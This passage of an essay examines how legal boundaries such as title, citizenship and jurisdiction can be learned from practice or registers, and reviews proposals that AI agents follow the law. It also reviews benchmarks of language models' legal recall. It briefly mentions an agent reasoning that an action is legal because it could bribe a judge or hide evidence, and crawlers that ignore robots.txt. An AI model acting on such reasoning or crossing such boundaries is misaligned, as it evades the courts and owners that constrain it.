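Roberts warned that the reasoning would extend to four more reservations, covering the eastern half of the state, and that courts might have to throw out decades of convictions. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest criminal court did recognize the four reservations, those of the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole. But it also decided that year that *McGirt* did not apply to convictions that were already final, so most old convictions stood.

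The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022). Victor Castro-Huerta, who is not an Indian (the term in the federal statutes), had severely neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. Oklahoma had convicted him, and after *McGirt* he argued that only the federal government could prosecute a crime against an Indian on a reservation. The Court rejected this argument, again by five votes to four. It held that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, which may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians there unless federal law prevents it.

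*Castro-Huerta* did not change the reservation's borders, but it did change what they mean. For a serious crime committed on one street in Tulsa, the two decisions produce roughly this pattern:

| Defendant | Victim | Who may prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | Anyone | The federal government, usually alongside the tribe |
| Not an Indian | Indian | The federal government or Oklahoma |
| Not an Indian | Not an Indian | Oklahoma |

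There are exceptions, such as tribes' power to try non-Indians for some crimes, including domestic violence. Oklahoma courts have also read *McGirt* narrowly. In December 2024, the state's highest criminal court held that Tulsa could prosecute an Osage man for drunk driving on the Creek reservation. In July 2025, the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the state could tax the income of a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation.

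A newcomer to Tulsa could therefore know exactly where the reservation is and still not know which government has authority over a particular driver. The agent in Skymeadow that learned which chieftain to obey had an easier problem, because everyone in its village obeyed the same one.

### A limit of 65 and a speed of 75

Suppose the speed limit on a highway is 65 mph and nearly everyone drives at 75. An observer who recorded only speeds would conclude that the limit was 75. Hindriks treats the posted limit as the rule and the usual speed as the regularity, and calls the institution weak because the two differ.

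He measures the strength of rules that mainly let people know what to expect from one another, such as driving on the right, primarily by how much compliance people expect. When a rule requires people to do something they would rather not do, he measures its strength by how much weight they give it when they decide. If drivers would choose 85 mph on an empty highway with no limit but drive 75 mph when the limit is 65, the limit slows them by 10 mph even though almost nobody obeys it.

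A better observer might find evidence of the legal limit. Drivers who slow to 65 when they see a patrol car, then speed up again, show that they know the rule. Speeding tickets are more direct evidence, but if the police stop only people who drive faster than 80, the tickets will point to a third number.

Oklahoma before 2020 is a different kind of case, despite the resemblance. Drivers at 75 know that they are breaking the limit, whereas Oklahoma's prosecutors thought they were following the law. On Hindriks's account, even a weak institution needs many people who expect others to believe in the rule, and hardly anyone believed that the reservation still existed. An observer would therefore have found nothing in everyday conduct in Oklahoma that revealed the rule, as drivers' braking reveals the speed limit.

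Oklahomans did share a belief in a more general rule, that Congress decides whether a reservation exists and the Supreme Court has the last word on what Congress decided. This institution was strong enough that federal and tribal prosecutors took over the cases the state could no longer bring, even though Oklahoma's governor objected loudly to *McGirt*. An observer could have predicted that officials would obey such a ruling, but not what the ruling would be. *McGirt* is a real example of the universal error that troubled both Searle and the equilibrium theorists.

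### Twelve years in a field

Legal status sometimes changes to match long practice. Under adverse possession, a person who openly occupies someone else's land without permission for long enough can become its owner.

In the best-known modern English case, *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham*, a property developer owned 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire. It let the Grahams, who farmed next door, graze the land under an agreement that ran out at the end of 1983. The developer refused to renew because it hoped to build there. The Grahams asked again, got no answer, and went on farming the land much as before. In 2002, the House of Lords held that the developer had lost the land because the Grahams had controlled it for twelve years, intending to possess it and without the owner's permission, even though they would have been willing to pay if the developer had asked.

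The Grahams' farming looked much the same in 1983, 1990 and 1999, but their legal status changed. They were farming with permission in 1983 and trespassing in 1990, so an observer who took them for the owners would have been wrong in both years. By 1999, the observer would have been right. Their status changed because a written agreement ended and a deadline passed, neither of which was visible in the field.

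The developer was the registered owner throughout, but at that time registration didn't protect it. Parliament had meanwhile passed the Land Registration Act 2002, which makes registered land much harder to take in this way:

1. After ten years, the occupier may apply to become the registered owner.
2. The Land Registry writes to the present owner.
3. If the owner objects, the application normally fails. There are a few exceptions, such as a strip beside the occupier's own land that he reasonably believed was his.
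4. If the owner then does nothing for two more years, the occupier may apply again and will usually succeed.

Under these rules, the developer could have kept its land by answering a letter and then going to court in time.

In Minnesota, fifteen years of adverse possession can give someone title to most land, but they cannot gain title to land in the state's Torrens system, in which the government certifies who owns each parcel, however long they occupy it. Both kinds of land exist in the same counties. Two families could each fence in a strip of a neighbour's land and keep the fence up for twenty years, and one might own its strip while the other was still trespassing. An observer who had learned the rule perfectly from the family that gained title would wrongly conclude that the other family owned its strip too.

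### Native title in Australia

Australian courts also consider practice when they decide whether Aboriginal people or Torres Strait Islanders hold native title, but they consider a particular kind of practice over a much longer period. The doctrine dates from *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). The Meriam people of the Murray Islands had gardened family plots, with boundaries known to their neighbours, since before Britain annexed the islands in 1879. Queensland maintained that the annexation had made the Crown the absolute owner, but the High Court held that the Meriam people's title had survived. An observer would therefore have judged the legal position correctly from the islanders' conduct but wrongly from the officials'.

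Parliament then set out a test in the Native Title Act 1993. Claimants have to show that:

- they hold rights in the land under traditional laws that they acknowledge and traditional customs that they observe;
- those laws and customs connect them with the land;
- the common law of Australia recognizes the rights.

In *Yorta Yorta v Victoria* (2002), the High Court added a strict test for what counts as "traditional". The laws and customs must come from a society that existed before the British claimed sovereignty, and that society must have kept observing them, substantially without interruption, ever since. The Yorta Yorta claimed land and waters along the Murray River. They had campaigned for the land since the nineteenth century and still looked after sites there, so an observer would have had good reason to think they had a special connection with it. But the trial judge found that their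 ancestors had stopped living by the traditional laws before the end of the nineteenth century, and the High Court dismissed their appeal.

The judge relied heavily on the memoirs of Edward Curr, a settler who had grazed sheep in the area in the 1840s. This result is troubling because settlers like him largely caused the interruption. In 2004, Victoria agreed to give the Yorta Yorta a role in managing some of the public land, so their recognized connection now rests partly on an agreement instead of native title.

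A land grant can also defeat a native title claim despite unbroken practice. In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the High Court held that a freehold grant near Darwin in 1882 had permanently extinguished any native title there, and that the land's later return to government hands did not revive it. Even if a community had never stopped using the land, its claim would have failed, and nobody could have known this without finding the grant.

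### Citizens by mistake

Hoda Muthana was born in New Jersey, grew up in Alabama and held a US passport, so few observers would have doubted her citizenship. In 2014, she left for Syria to join Islamic State, and in 2016, the State Department told her that she had never been a citizen.

The reason was that her father had been a diplomat at Yemen's mission to the United Nations, and the children of diplomats with immunity do not become citizens by being born in the United States. Yemen had dismissed him shortly before Muthana's birth in October 1994, but American authorities recorded receiving formal notice only in February 1995. A federal appeals court accepted in 2021 that he had kept his immunity until then. Muthana's citizenship therefore depended on the date of that notice, although the State Department had issued her passports.

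Her case is unusual because of what she did in Syria, but the rule has also affected people who did nothing wrong. In 2023, a doctor in Virginia who had lived as an American for more than sixty years applied to renew his passport. The State Department told him he wasn't a citizen, because his father had been an Iranian diplomat when the doctor was born in Washington.

Officials also sometimes treat a citizen as a foreigner. Davino Watson was born in Jamaica and became a US citizen as a teenager when his father was naturalized. In 2008, immigration officers detained him as a deportable foreigner. He told them he was a citizen and gave them his father's name, Hopeton Ulando Watson. They looked up a different man, Hopeton Livingston Watson, who wasn't a citizen, and kept Davino Watson in detention for about three and a half years. A court later refused him compensation because the time limit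 for suing had expired while he was still in detention.

In each of these cases, an observer who relied on what officials did, whether issuing passports or making arrests, would have been wrong about legal status. A register can correct such errors only if someone looks up the right entry.

### Birthright citizenship in 2026

The largest recent dispute over membership is about children born in the United States to mothers who are there unlawfully or temporarily. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025, President Trump ordered the executive branch to stop treating these children as citizens unless their father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

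In this case, settled practice agreed with the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the prevailing view since 1868 had been that virtually every child born on American soil was a citizen. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), decided on 30 June, confirmed this and struck down the order. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the opinion, explained that "jurisdiction" meant the power to govern people within the country's territory, and that tourists and unlawful immigrants are subject to that power like anyone else. Diplomats are one of the few exceptions.

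But the majority based this conclusion on the amendment's words and the English common law behind them, not on practice since 1868. Under that common law, a child born in Britain to a foreign woman was a British subject even if she left with the baby the next day. Roberts wrote that "postenactment history cannot override the text". He was referring to the 1880s, when the State Department had begun to deny citizenship to some people born in the United States and several scholars had argued that citizenship should depend on where the parents had their permanent home. An observer who studied the department's decisions in 1890 would therefore have learned a narrower rule, which the Court rejected in 1898 in Wong Kim Ark.

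Roberts's position is compatible with his dissent in *McGirt*, because he also treated later practice there only as evidence of what the lawmakers had meant. But he evidently gave later practice much more weight when the statutes did not mention a border than when a constitutional clause seemed clear to him.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave practice a larger role than the majority did. He agreed that the order was illegal, but only because it violated a citizenship statute that uses the same words as the amendment. One of his reasons was that the executive branch had consistently read the statute broadly until 2025. In his view, Congress could change the statute. Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented, so the practice kept its constitutional protection by one vote. *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* (Coyle, 2026) points out that the Court affirmed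 what the public had understood for over a century, but that four of the nine justices rejected the majority's reading of the Constitution.

President Trump then called on Congress to end birthright citizenship by legislation. He claimed that this needed no constitutional amendment, but legal experts disagreed, according to *Trump's Dubious Claim that Birthright Citizenship Could Still Be Overturned with Legislation* (Farley, 2026). On 6 August, he signed two new orders. *Trump signs new orders targeting birthright citizenship, weeks after Supreme Court ruling* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the first would exclude children of foreign nationals who work for foreign governments, such as embassy and consulate staff, and children of members of foreign terrorist groups. The second concerns "birth tourism", which is travel to the United States to have a baby.

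The first order would widen an existing exception for diplomats, so the argument has moved from the general rule to its exceptions, which were also at issue in Muthana's case. On 2 September, Judge Deborah Boardman blocked both orders. JURIST's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration’s latest attempt to end birthright citizenship* (2026) reports that she did so largely because they conflict with *Barbara*. In her opinion in *CASA v. Trump* (2026), she wrote that the Supreme Court had removed any doubt about what the clause means, and added, "Or so it seemed." Her preliminary injunction stops the government from enforcing the orders while the lawsuit continues.

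### Why strangers usually get it right

Disputes like these reach the higher courts because something unusual has happened, so they are weak evidence of how often practice and law diverge. Most people walk past hundreds of houses and cars every day without trespassing or stealing, though very few have read a deed. The legal scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith argue that property law takes the form it does partly to make this possible.

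Merrill and Smith start from the premise that a property right binds everyone. If Ann signs a contract with Ben, only the two of them need to understand it, but if she owns a field, every passer-by has a duty to stay off. They argue that the law therefore gives outsiders a simple rule, to keep out of things that are marked in the usual way as owned. The rule is crude, since under American law even someone who runs across a stranger's lawn at midnight and bends a few blades of grass has committed a trespass. But it is easy to understand, and outsiders don't have to learn what each owner allows.

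For the same reason, the law recognizes only a few kinds of property rights. In a 2000 article, Merrill and Smith imagine that the owner of a watch could sell someone the right to own it on Mondays only. Both might be happy with the deal, but everyone else who bought a second-hand watch would have to check who owned it on Mondays. Courts generally refuse to recognize such rights as property, though people can agree to share a watch by contract.

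*Entitlements to Things in a Complex World* (Henry Smith, 2023) compares property to a car, whose brakes and windscreen wipers each have many interacting parts but hardly affect each other. What Ann does with her soil, water and crops is similarly complicated, but most of it matters little to people outside her field. The law can therefore leave those choices to her, and everyone else needs to know only where the boundary is. This works less well once other people have rights inside the boundary. If some villagers may enter Ann's land to pick berries and others to hunt, crossing the boundary no longer identifies a trespasser, and somebody has to watch what each visitor does.

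If Merrill and Smith are right, a newcomer needs much less information to respect title than to identify who holds it. Identifying a parcel's owner took about 9 bits in the valley with 500 possible owners, but a newcomer who owns nothing there and knows that every parcel has an owner can keep off other people's land with no further information. If a tenth of the parcels are common land, finding out whether a given parcel is common takes at most 0.47 bits. A stranger could have respected the boundary of the Grahams' field in this way in every year of the dispute, since he had no right to be there whoever owned it. But a newcomer who has to ask permission, pay rent or buy the land needs to know who the owner is.

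Toomey (2023), in *Property's Boundaries*, argues that ownership is a concept of absolute control that exists outside the law, and that judge-made property law gets its legitimacy from that concept. If so, a newcomer might learn the core of ownership without reading any law. But Toomey's theory is about which kinds of things can be owned, such as cells or personal data. He mainly leaves legislatures to decide who should own what and how ownership should be governed, including whether a squatter needs ten years or twelve to gain title.

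### What gardeners in Vancouver thought

Merrill and Smith offer little social research to support their claims about how ordinary people understand boundaries. Blomley (2016), in *The Boundaries of Property*, tested the claims against interviews from 2000 in Strathcona, an old and densely gardened neighbourhood of Vancouver. He and his assistants held 36 interviews with 42 residents, 32 homeowners and 10 renters. They showed the residents photographs, some chosen to provoke, of high hedges, plants that had spread over a property line and other boundary problems.

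Blomley reasoned that if Merrill and Smith were right, residents should understand a boundary simply as a signal to keep out, and should have a strong and automatic sense that crossing it is wrong. He found that boundaries could also have complex and ambiguous meanings, which depended on relations between neighbours, and that people's moral intuitions did not always favour exclusion. Some renters were stricter about boundaries than some owners, and the same person could hold seemingly conflicting views in different situations. Tenure, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences well.

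Strathcona's gardeners also often planted beyond their own lots, on strips of city land beside the street. A newcomer who took the edge of the flower bed as the boundary would have thought some of that land belonged to the residents.

The study is good evidence that signals can be unclear at the edges of people's land. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Blomley recruited residents through personal contacts and didn't intend them to be a representative sample. Neighbours are also likely to be flexible about gardens, and the same people might have been much less relaxed about a stranger in their kitchen. A reasonable reading is that Merrill and Smith describe well what a boundary means to a stranger, while neighbours who have dealt with one another for years add permissions that a stranger can't see.

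Their argument is also about property, and it doesn't carry over easily to membership or jurisdiction. Birthplace is a fairly simple signal of citizenship, and in *Barbara* Roberts contrasted it favourably with the parents' permanent home, which is often hard to determine. But you can't tell where people were born by looking at them, and a police officer who stops a car in Tulsa can't see whether the driver belongs to a tribe. The Creek Nation and local police forces have dealt with this partly by authorizing each other's officers, so that whoever is on the scene can make an arrest and lawyers can work out later which government may prosecute.

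## Giving a system explicit rules and a legal system to refer to

An onlooker cannot see some of the facts that determine a boundary, such as a driver's tribal membership or the passing of a deadline. A developer who wants a machine to respect such boundaries could give it the rules in writing and connect it to the registers and courts that apply them. Researchers have tried this with a few rules inside a program, and several groups now propose it for whole bodies of law.

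### A rule for title that a program can run

Computer scientists who build software institutions have borrowed Searle's formula almost unchanged. In these systems, many programs, called agents, deal with one another, and constitutive rules determine what each event counts as. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, defines these "counts-as" rules precisely enough for a computer to work out what follows. A small set for Ann's parcel might look like this:

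- **Conditions:** The holder of title to a parcel signs a deed that names a new owner, and the registrar records the deed.
- **Resulting status:** Under the valley's land law, the recording counts as a transfer of title to the person named.
- **Attached permissions:** Whoever holds title may enter the parcel, graze it, let others in and sign a deed for it. Everyone else must keep out unless the holder has let them in.

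Suppose the program starts with Ann as the holder of parcel 17. On Tuesday the registrar records a deed from Ann to Ben, so the program makes Ben the holder, and Ann now needs his permission to enter. If Ann signs another deed on Wednesday, this time to Clara, Ben remains the holder because Ann no longer has title to transfer. The conditions and the status together correspond to Hindriks and Guala's base rule, and the permissions to their status rule. Unlike in their property game, Ann's signature changes what other people must do.

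The program gives an exact answer for any sequence of events reported to it, but it can't check the reports. If the registrar records a forged deed and enters the signature as Ann's, the program will transfer her title. A designer could require the signature to be genuine, but then somebody would have to decide whether it is genuine before the program could apply the rule.

King extends the formula to rules about rules. In one case study, national regulations on data retention have to comply with a European directive and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. When lower-level rules conflict with higher-level ones, King's method can look for the smallest set of additions, deletions and changes that would resolve the conflict. Rules can also change other rules, as when a government's vote counts as enacting a new law. It is hard to work out whether such a change is valid because each change can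 alter the conditions for the next one. For example, if the valley abolished the office of registrar, nobody could transfer land under the old rule, and the valley would need a new rule before the next sale.

### Four agents who want a book

Counts-as rules work best when one designer controls both the rules and the agents. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, describe what goes wrong when different programmers write the agents. Bob's goal is to "have a book", Alice's is to "get a book", François's is to "obtenir a book" and João's is to "ter a book". They all enter a bookshop where making a transfer counts as "pay". Bob's plan calls for an action that counts as "pay", so he makes a transfer and gets his book. An agent whose plan calls for "remit" or "afford" finds no matching action, because these programs treat "pay"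 only as a label and can't tell that another word means much the same.

The designer can add a rule for each newcomer, but the rules multiply. In a further example, the four agents can also visit a library, a friend's bookshelf and a shelf in a hostel. Each of the four places needs a rule for each agent, which makes 16 rules. In the library, signing a loan has to count as paying, renting, donating and replacing, although the library only lends books and nobody pays for them.

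Cunha and colleagues propose a separate document that lists the purposes each status serves. Agents can then look for an action that leads to having a book, whatever the institution calls it. This is tidier because the constitutive rules no longer change when a new agent arrives, but somebody still has to anticipate who will come and add their goals to the document.

A language model would have little trouble with "obtenir" or "remit", but it would rely on knowledge of what words mean, which nobody had written into the institution. The purposes also don't distinguish owning a book from borrowing it. Paying in the bookshop and signing a loan in the library both let Bob have a book, but only paying makes it his to sell. An agent that chose its actions only by their purpose could easily sell the library's copy.

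### What a token settles

Object-capability systems control access with tokens, called capabilities, instead of descriptions of rights. A program can use an object, such as a file or a motor, only if it holds a token for that object. Programs can't forge tokens, so they have to get them from programs that already have them. A programmer can follow the principle of least authority by giving each program only the tokens its task requires. Critch's electrician, for example, would get a token for the thermostat but not for the email account.

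Suppose a computer controls the gate to Ann's parcel, and Ann gives Ben's robot a token that opens it. The gate's program only has to check whether a request comes with a valid token, which always has a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't need a concept of grazing, ownership or Ben. The robot can pass the token to the vet's robot if the design allows it. Ann can route the token through a small program that she can switch off when the visit is over.

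Holding title to the land is different from holding the token that opens the gate. A thief who copies the token can open the gate but doesn't own the land, and Ann still owns it if she loses every copy. If she sells the parcel, the buyer becomes the owner when the registrar records the deed, even if Ann still has the only working token. A court can find that the land was Clara's all along without any change to the gate. Title also binds people who never use the gate, such as a walker who climbs over the fence.

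A legislature could close much of this gap by declaring that whoever holds the token owns the land. But ownership would then come from the law, which would still need a rule about thieves. Tokens are more useful for limiting mistakes. A robot that wrongly concludes that the parcel is Ben's still can't open the gate without a token.

### Proposals that AI agents should follow the law

Writing every rule in code is impractical for a machine that may deal with any part of the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that it is also unnecessary. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code in advance, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that language models can already read statutes as written and search for current ones. They expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases. They propose that the law impose duties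 directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They consider this most urgent for agents that work for governments, which often have legal immunity when their agents break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, under which employees remain accountable for breaking the law on an employer's orders.

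The proposal doesn't cover every law. O'Keefe had introduced the idea in a 2022 series of online posts. In the discussion of the first, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, he explained that he meant some defined set of human-made rules, since following all laws seemed hard and unnecessary. A reader objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This may be true of the law against murder, but the objection is much less convincing for conventional boundaries, since people's preferences don't determine which rule of title they follow or whose name is on the deed to parcel 17.

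An agent also needs a way to decide what an unclear law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. American federal judges do something similar, called an "Erie guess", when they have to apply state law that the state's courts haven't settled. The prediction must exclude illegitimate influences, so an agent may not reason that its action is legal because it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

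Predicting how a court would rule has limits. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch will probably never reach a court. Even when a rule does reach a court, the answer can depend on how far the case is appealed. In the dispute over the Grahams' field, the trial judge ruled for the Grahams, the Court of Appeal for the developer, and the House of Lords for the Grahams again.

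The idea became part of a broader programme in January 2026, when Kolt, Caputo and colleagues proposed in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers use the content of law, its methods of interpretation and its institutional structures to guide AI systems. They treat compliance with law as a minimum standard of good conduct, to be combined with other methods. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also treats legal alignment as an emerging field, and calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence without deliberate work.

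O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. They argue that law has an advantage over morality as a basis for constraints because it comes from a fairly small set of authoritative sources and has established ways of settling disputes. The advantage is especially large for property title, since moral philosophy offers little guidance on which of two honest claimants owns a strip of land.

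The workshop's participants also discussed the dangers of obeying the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A law-following car might drive at 65 mph on a highway where everyone else drives at 75. In privacy law, automatic compliance could apply rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. Developers would also have to choose whether an agent interprets a statute by its wording or its purpose. The highway speed limit is clear, but nearly everyone breaks it, and the proposal doesn't say how much weight an agent should give such a rule.

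### Whose law, and as of what date

Before an agent can follow the law, it has to find out which law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that this could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people affected by its actions are. Suppose a user in Berlin asks an agent running on a server in Ireland to put up a fence on land in Minnesota. Under these criteria, at least three legal systems could apply.

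The best criterion depends on the boundary. Courts generally decide title to land by the law of the place where the land lies, so Minnesota's law determines whose strip it is, though the contract with the fencing company may name another law. A person's location is often a poor guide to citizenship, because each country decides who its own citizens are. French law, for example, determines that a Frenchwoman in Tokyo is still French.

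Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have authority to choose which law applies. A user who could choose freely might avoid an inconvenient law by claiming to live somewhere else. A developer can specify a jurisdiction in the system's instructions, but this doesn't bind the neighbour whose land is at stake. Courts have rules for conflicts between laws, but those rules differ from country to country, so two courts may each conclude that their own law applies. A machine can report such a conflict and avoid acting until someone resolves it, but it can't resolve the conflict itself by reading the laws more carefully.

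The law also changes. Kolt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because legislatures and courts keep the target of alignment up to date without any work by the developer. The system still has to learn about each change, so they suggest giving it regularly updated databases for each jurisdiction to consult when it acts. It would also need to know when each change takes effect. Parliament passed the Land Registration Act in 2002, but it came into force only in October 2003, so a system that applied it from the day it passed would have protected some landowners too early.

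A court can also find that the prevailing understanding of the law had been wrong for years, as in *McGirt*. A database would need to record both when a rule applied and when people discovered that it did. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish an official who ignored the law from one who followed the best understanding available at the time.

Machines that adopted every legal change immediately would create a further problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge reinterpreting a law for every law-following agent in the country, so that one judge's eccentric view or honest mistake could have enormous effects. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

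### Recalling a rule, choosing a law and finding a record

Suppose someone asks a language model, "My fence has stood on my neighbour's strip for twenty years. Is the strip mine?" To answer, the model has to do three different things:

| Task | What the model needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the applicable law | The strip is in Minnesota | The user, or a map |
| Recalling or finding the rule | Fifteen years can be enough, but never for Torrens land | Minnesota's statutes and cases |
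| Looking up the record | This parcel is Torrens land, and the neighbour is its certified owner | The county's land records |

A model can do well at one of these tasks and fail at another. It might state Minnesota's rules correctly but apply them to a fence in Ontario. It might also choose the right law and state the right rule, but fail to check whether the parcel is in the Torrens system.

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested whether two models could recall three income limits in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The limits for pregnant women, infants and parents vary by state, so Feng asked for all three in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Each model answered every question twice, without looking anything up. Feng then checked whether each wrong number was the correct one for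 another state.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, pregnancy** | 59% | 57% |
| **Correct answers, infants** | 48% | 68% |
| **Correct answers, parents** | 21% | 28% |
| **Questions answered both times with another state's number** | 10 | 25 |
| **The same, counting every wrong number that matched another state's** | 37 | 47 |

The last two rows differ because an answer that matches another state's limit may instead be an old limit from the right state. Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. This is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the model had probably reproduced Oklahoma's old rule. Feng counted an answer as another state's only if it matched none of the right state's own limits back to 2018. One such answer was GPT-5.6 Sol's 405% for infants in New Mexico, which is New York's limit.

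The distinction matters because correcting an old number requires newer data, while correcting another state's number requires a better link between rule and place. Feng ran both models with little or no reasoning and no access to search, so the results are good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on a model's memory for such numbers, but weak evidence about how an agent that looks them up would perform. Feng cites a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues as evidence that the rate of invented legal answers varies by jurisdiction. Feng's test goes further by identifying where some of the wrong answers may have come from.

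Access to statutes helps a model only if it uses the right country's. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response assumed.

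When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed American law, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed this pattern. An English speaker in Canada or a Chinese speaker in Germany could therefore get a fluent answer based on the wrong country's law. A search tool wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that assumes American law can retrieve the American statute and quote it accurately.

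The demand for a single answer made this much worse. Without added instructions, the American models compared several countries or stayed general for about 70% of the English prompts. They did so for only 56% of the Chinese prompts, and assumed Chinese law for 43%. The prompts named no country, so no single country's law was correct. The test therefore measures what models assume when they lack information, and a developer could avoid much of the problem by having the model ask where the user is.

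Naming the jurisdiction doesn't remove every error. For *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 385 groups of facts that mention no country and asked what follows from each under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on the guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent.

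The benchmark's 6,149 questions include three kinds of task: answering for one jurisdiction, choosing the right combination of answers for all three, and matching each jurisdiction to its answer from a list. Yang and colleagues found that models could often choose the right combination but failed to match the answers to the jurisdictions, and that models had trouble citing the correct legal sources. This resembles Feng's result, in that the model produces a real rule but attaches it to the wrong place.

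The questions may be easier than ordinary legal problems. Yang and colleagues sent a question to legal professionals for review only if three language models had agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. That check removed many bad questions, but probably also some good ones that language models find hard.

Real clients also leave out facts. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in multi-turn legal consultations and scores them separately on Chinese and American law. On Chinese law, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.96 for the support behind its claims but only 0.61 for resolving the facts and legal issues. The benchmark tests work within each legal system, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can tell which system applies.

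None of these four tests required a model to look up who owns a parcel or whether a particular person is a citizen. Better legal knowledge can't supply such facts, just as it couldn't supply the contents of the valley's register. Looking up a record is often mechanically easy, but the machine still has to find the right one, which the officers who detained Davino Watson failed to do.

### Whether chasing a fox counts as occupying it

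Even a machine with the right law and the right record has to apply words such as "occupies" and "resident" to particular cases. New York's Supreme Court faced this problem in *Pierson v. Post* (1805). Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with his hounds when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Both sides accepted that people acquire wild animals by occupancy, a version of the rule of first occupation. They disagreed about whether chasing a fox counts as occupying it. The majority held that it doesn't, although trapping or mortally wounding the fox might have been enough. Judge Livingston dissented and thought the parties should have left the question to sportsmen.

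Researchers in AI and law have written down ownership rules for wild animals in a form a program can follow. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report mentions this work as an example of argument graphs, which set out step by step how legal arguments support a conclusion. Such a graph could include the rule that mortally wounding an animal counts as occupying it. But someone would still have to decide whether a particular wound was mortal, and a further rule about wounds would contain words that also need interpreting.

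The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of rules in borderline cases. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but it's less clear whether it forbids bicycles or roller skates. Hart argued that rules of interpretation can reduce this doubt but can't eliminate it, because they also use general words that need interpretation. Numbers can reduce the doubt too, but some remains. A tax law might define a resident as someone present in the country for at least 183 days a year, but officials must still decide whether three hours spent changing planes count as a day.

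The regress stops because people have learned from practice to apply words in much the same way. Nobody needs a definition to know that a lorry is a vehicle. So a machine with explicit rules still depends on what it has learned from how people speak and act. Language models have learned much of this. The workshop report describes a study of how people and models judge whether someone was negligent in failing to take a precaution. Human jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its costs and benefits, contrary to what most scholars recommend, and the models did the same.

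Ordinary usage can also mislead a model, because legal practice gives some words a special meaning. A tenant occupies a house in the everyday sense, but this doesn't count toward gaining title by adverse possession, because the owner has given permission. A model would have to learn that from legal texts and decisions rather than from ordinary conversation about houses.

Courts and registers can end a dispute without making every word precise, so open texture is a weaker objection to explicit rules than it may seem. Kolt and colleagues describe precedent, methods of interpretation and rules about rulemaking as partial solutions to the indeterminacy of law. A register replaces the question "Who occupies parcel 17?" with "Whose name is in the entry for parcel 17?", which nearly everyone will answer the same way. Once the court had ruled for Pierson, people could treat the fox as his even if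 they still disagreed about occupancy. The ruling was also a particular fact that a clerk, or now a machine, could look up.

The rules can still leave a new case in doubt, such as who owns a fox that was exhausted and cornered but not wounded. If a machine has time, it can ask the parties or wait for a court. If it has to act at once, it can choose the action easiest to undo, such as leaving a disputed fence where it is.

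This solution requires people to agree on which court or register has final authority, as they do in Ann's valley. In territory that both India and China claim, officials on each side can show a machine a valid law and a competent court. Telling the machine to obey the highest court would not help, because it would first have to find out which court's rulings people there follow.

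## How deployed AI agents treat other people's boundaries

A machine can identify the right authority, understand what it requires and still not comply. When an agent crosses a boundary, it may not have known the rule, may not have known the relevant fact, or may not have been disposed to respect them, and its behavior may look the same in each case. In some recent cases, an AI system or the company behind it clearly knew that someone objected, while in others nobody has established whether the system recognized the boundary.

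### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or to collect text for training an AI model. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of the site that are off limits, either to specific crawlers or to all of them. Like Searle's line of stones, the file can't physically keep anyone out, so a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the pages.

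Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the robots.txt file in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading servers. Other engineers adopted it though no law required them to. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard only in 2022, and warned in the text that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

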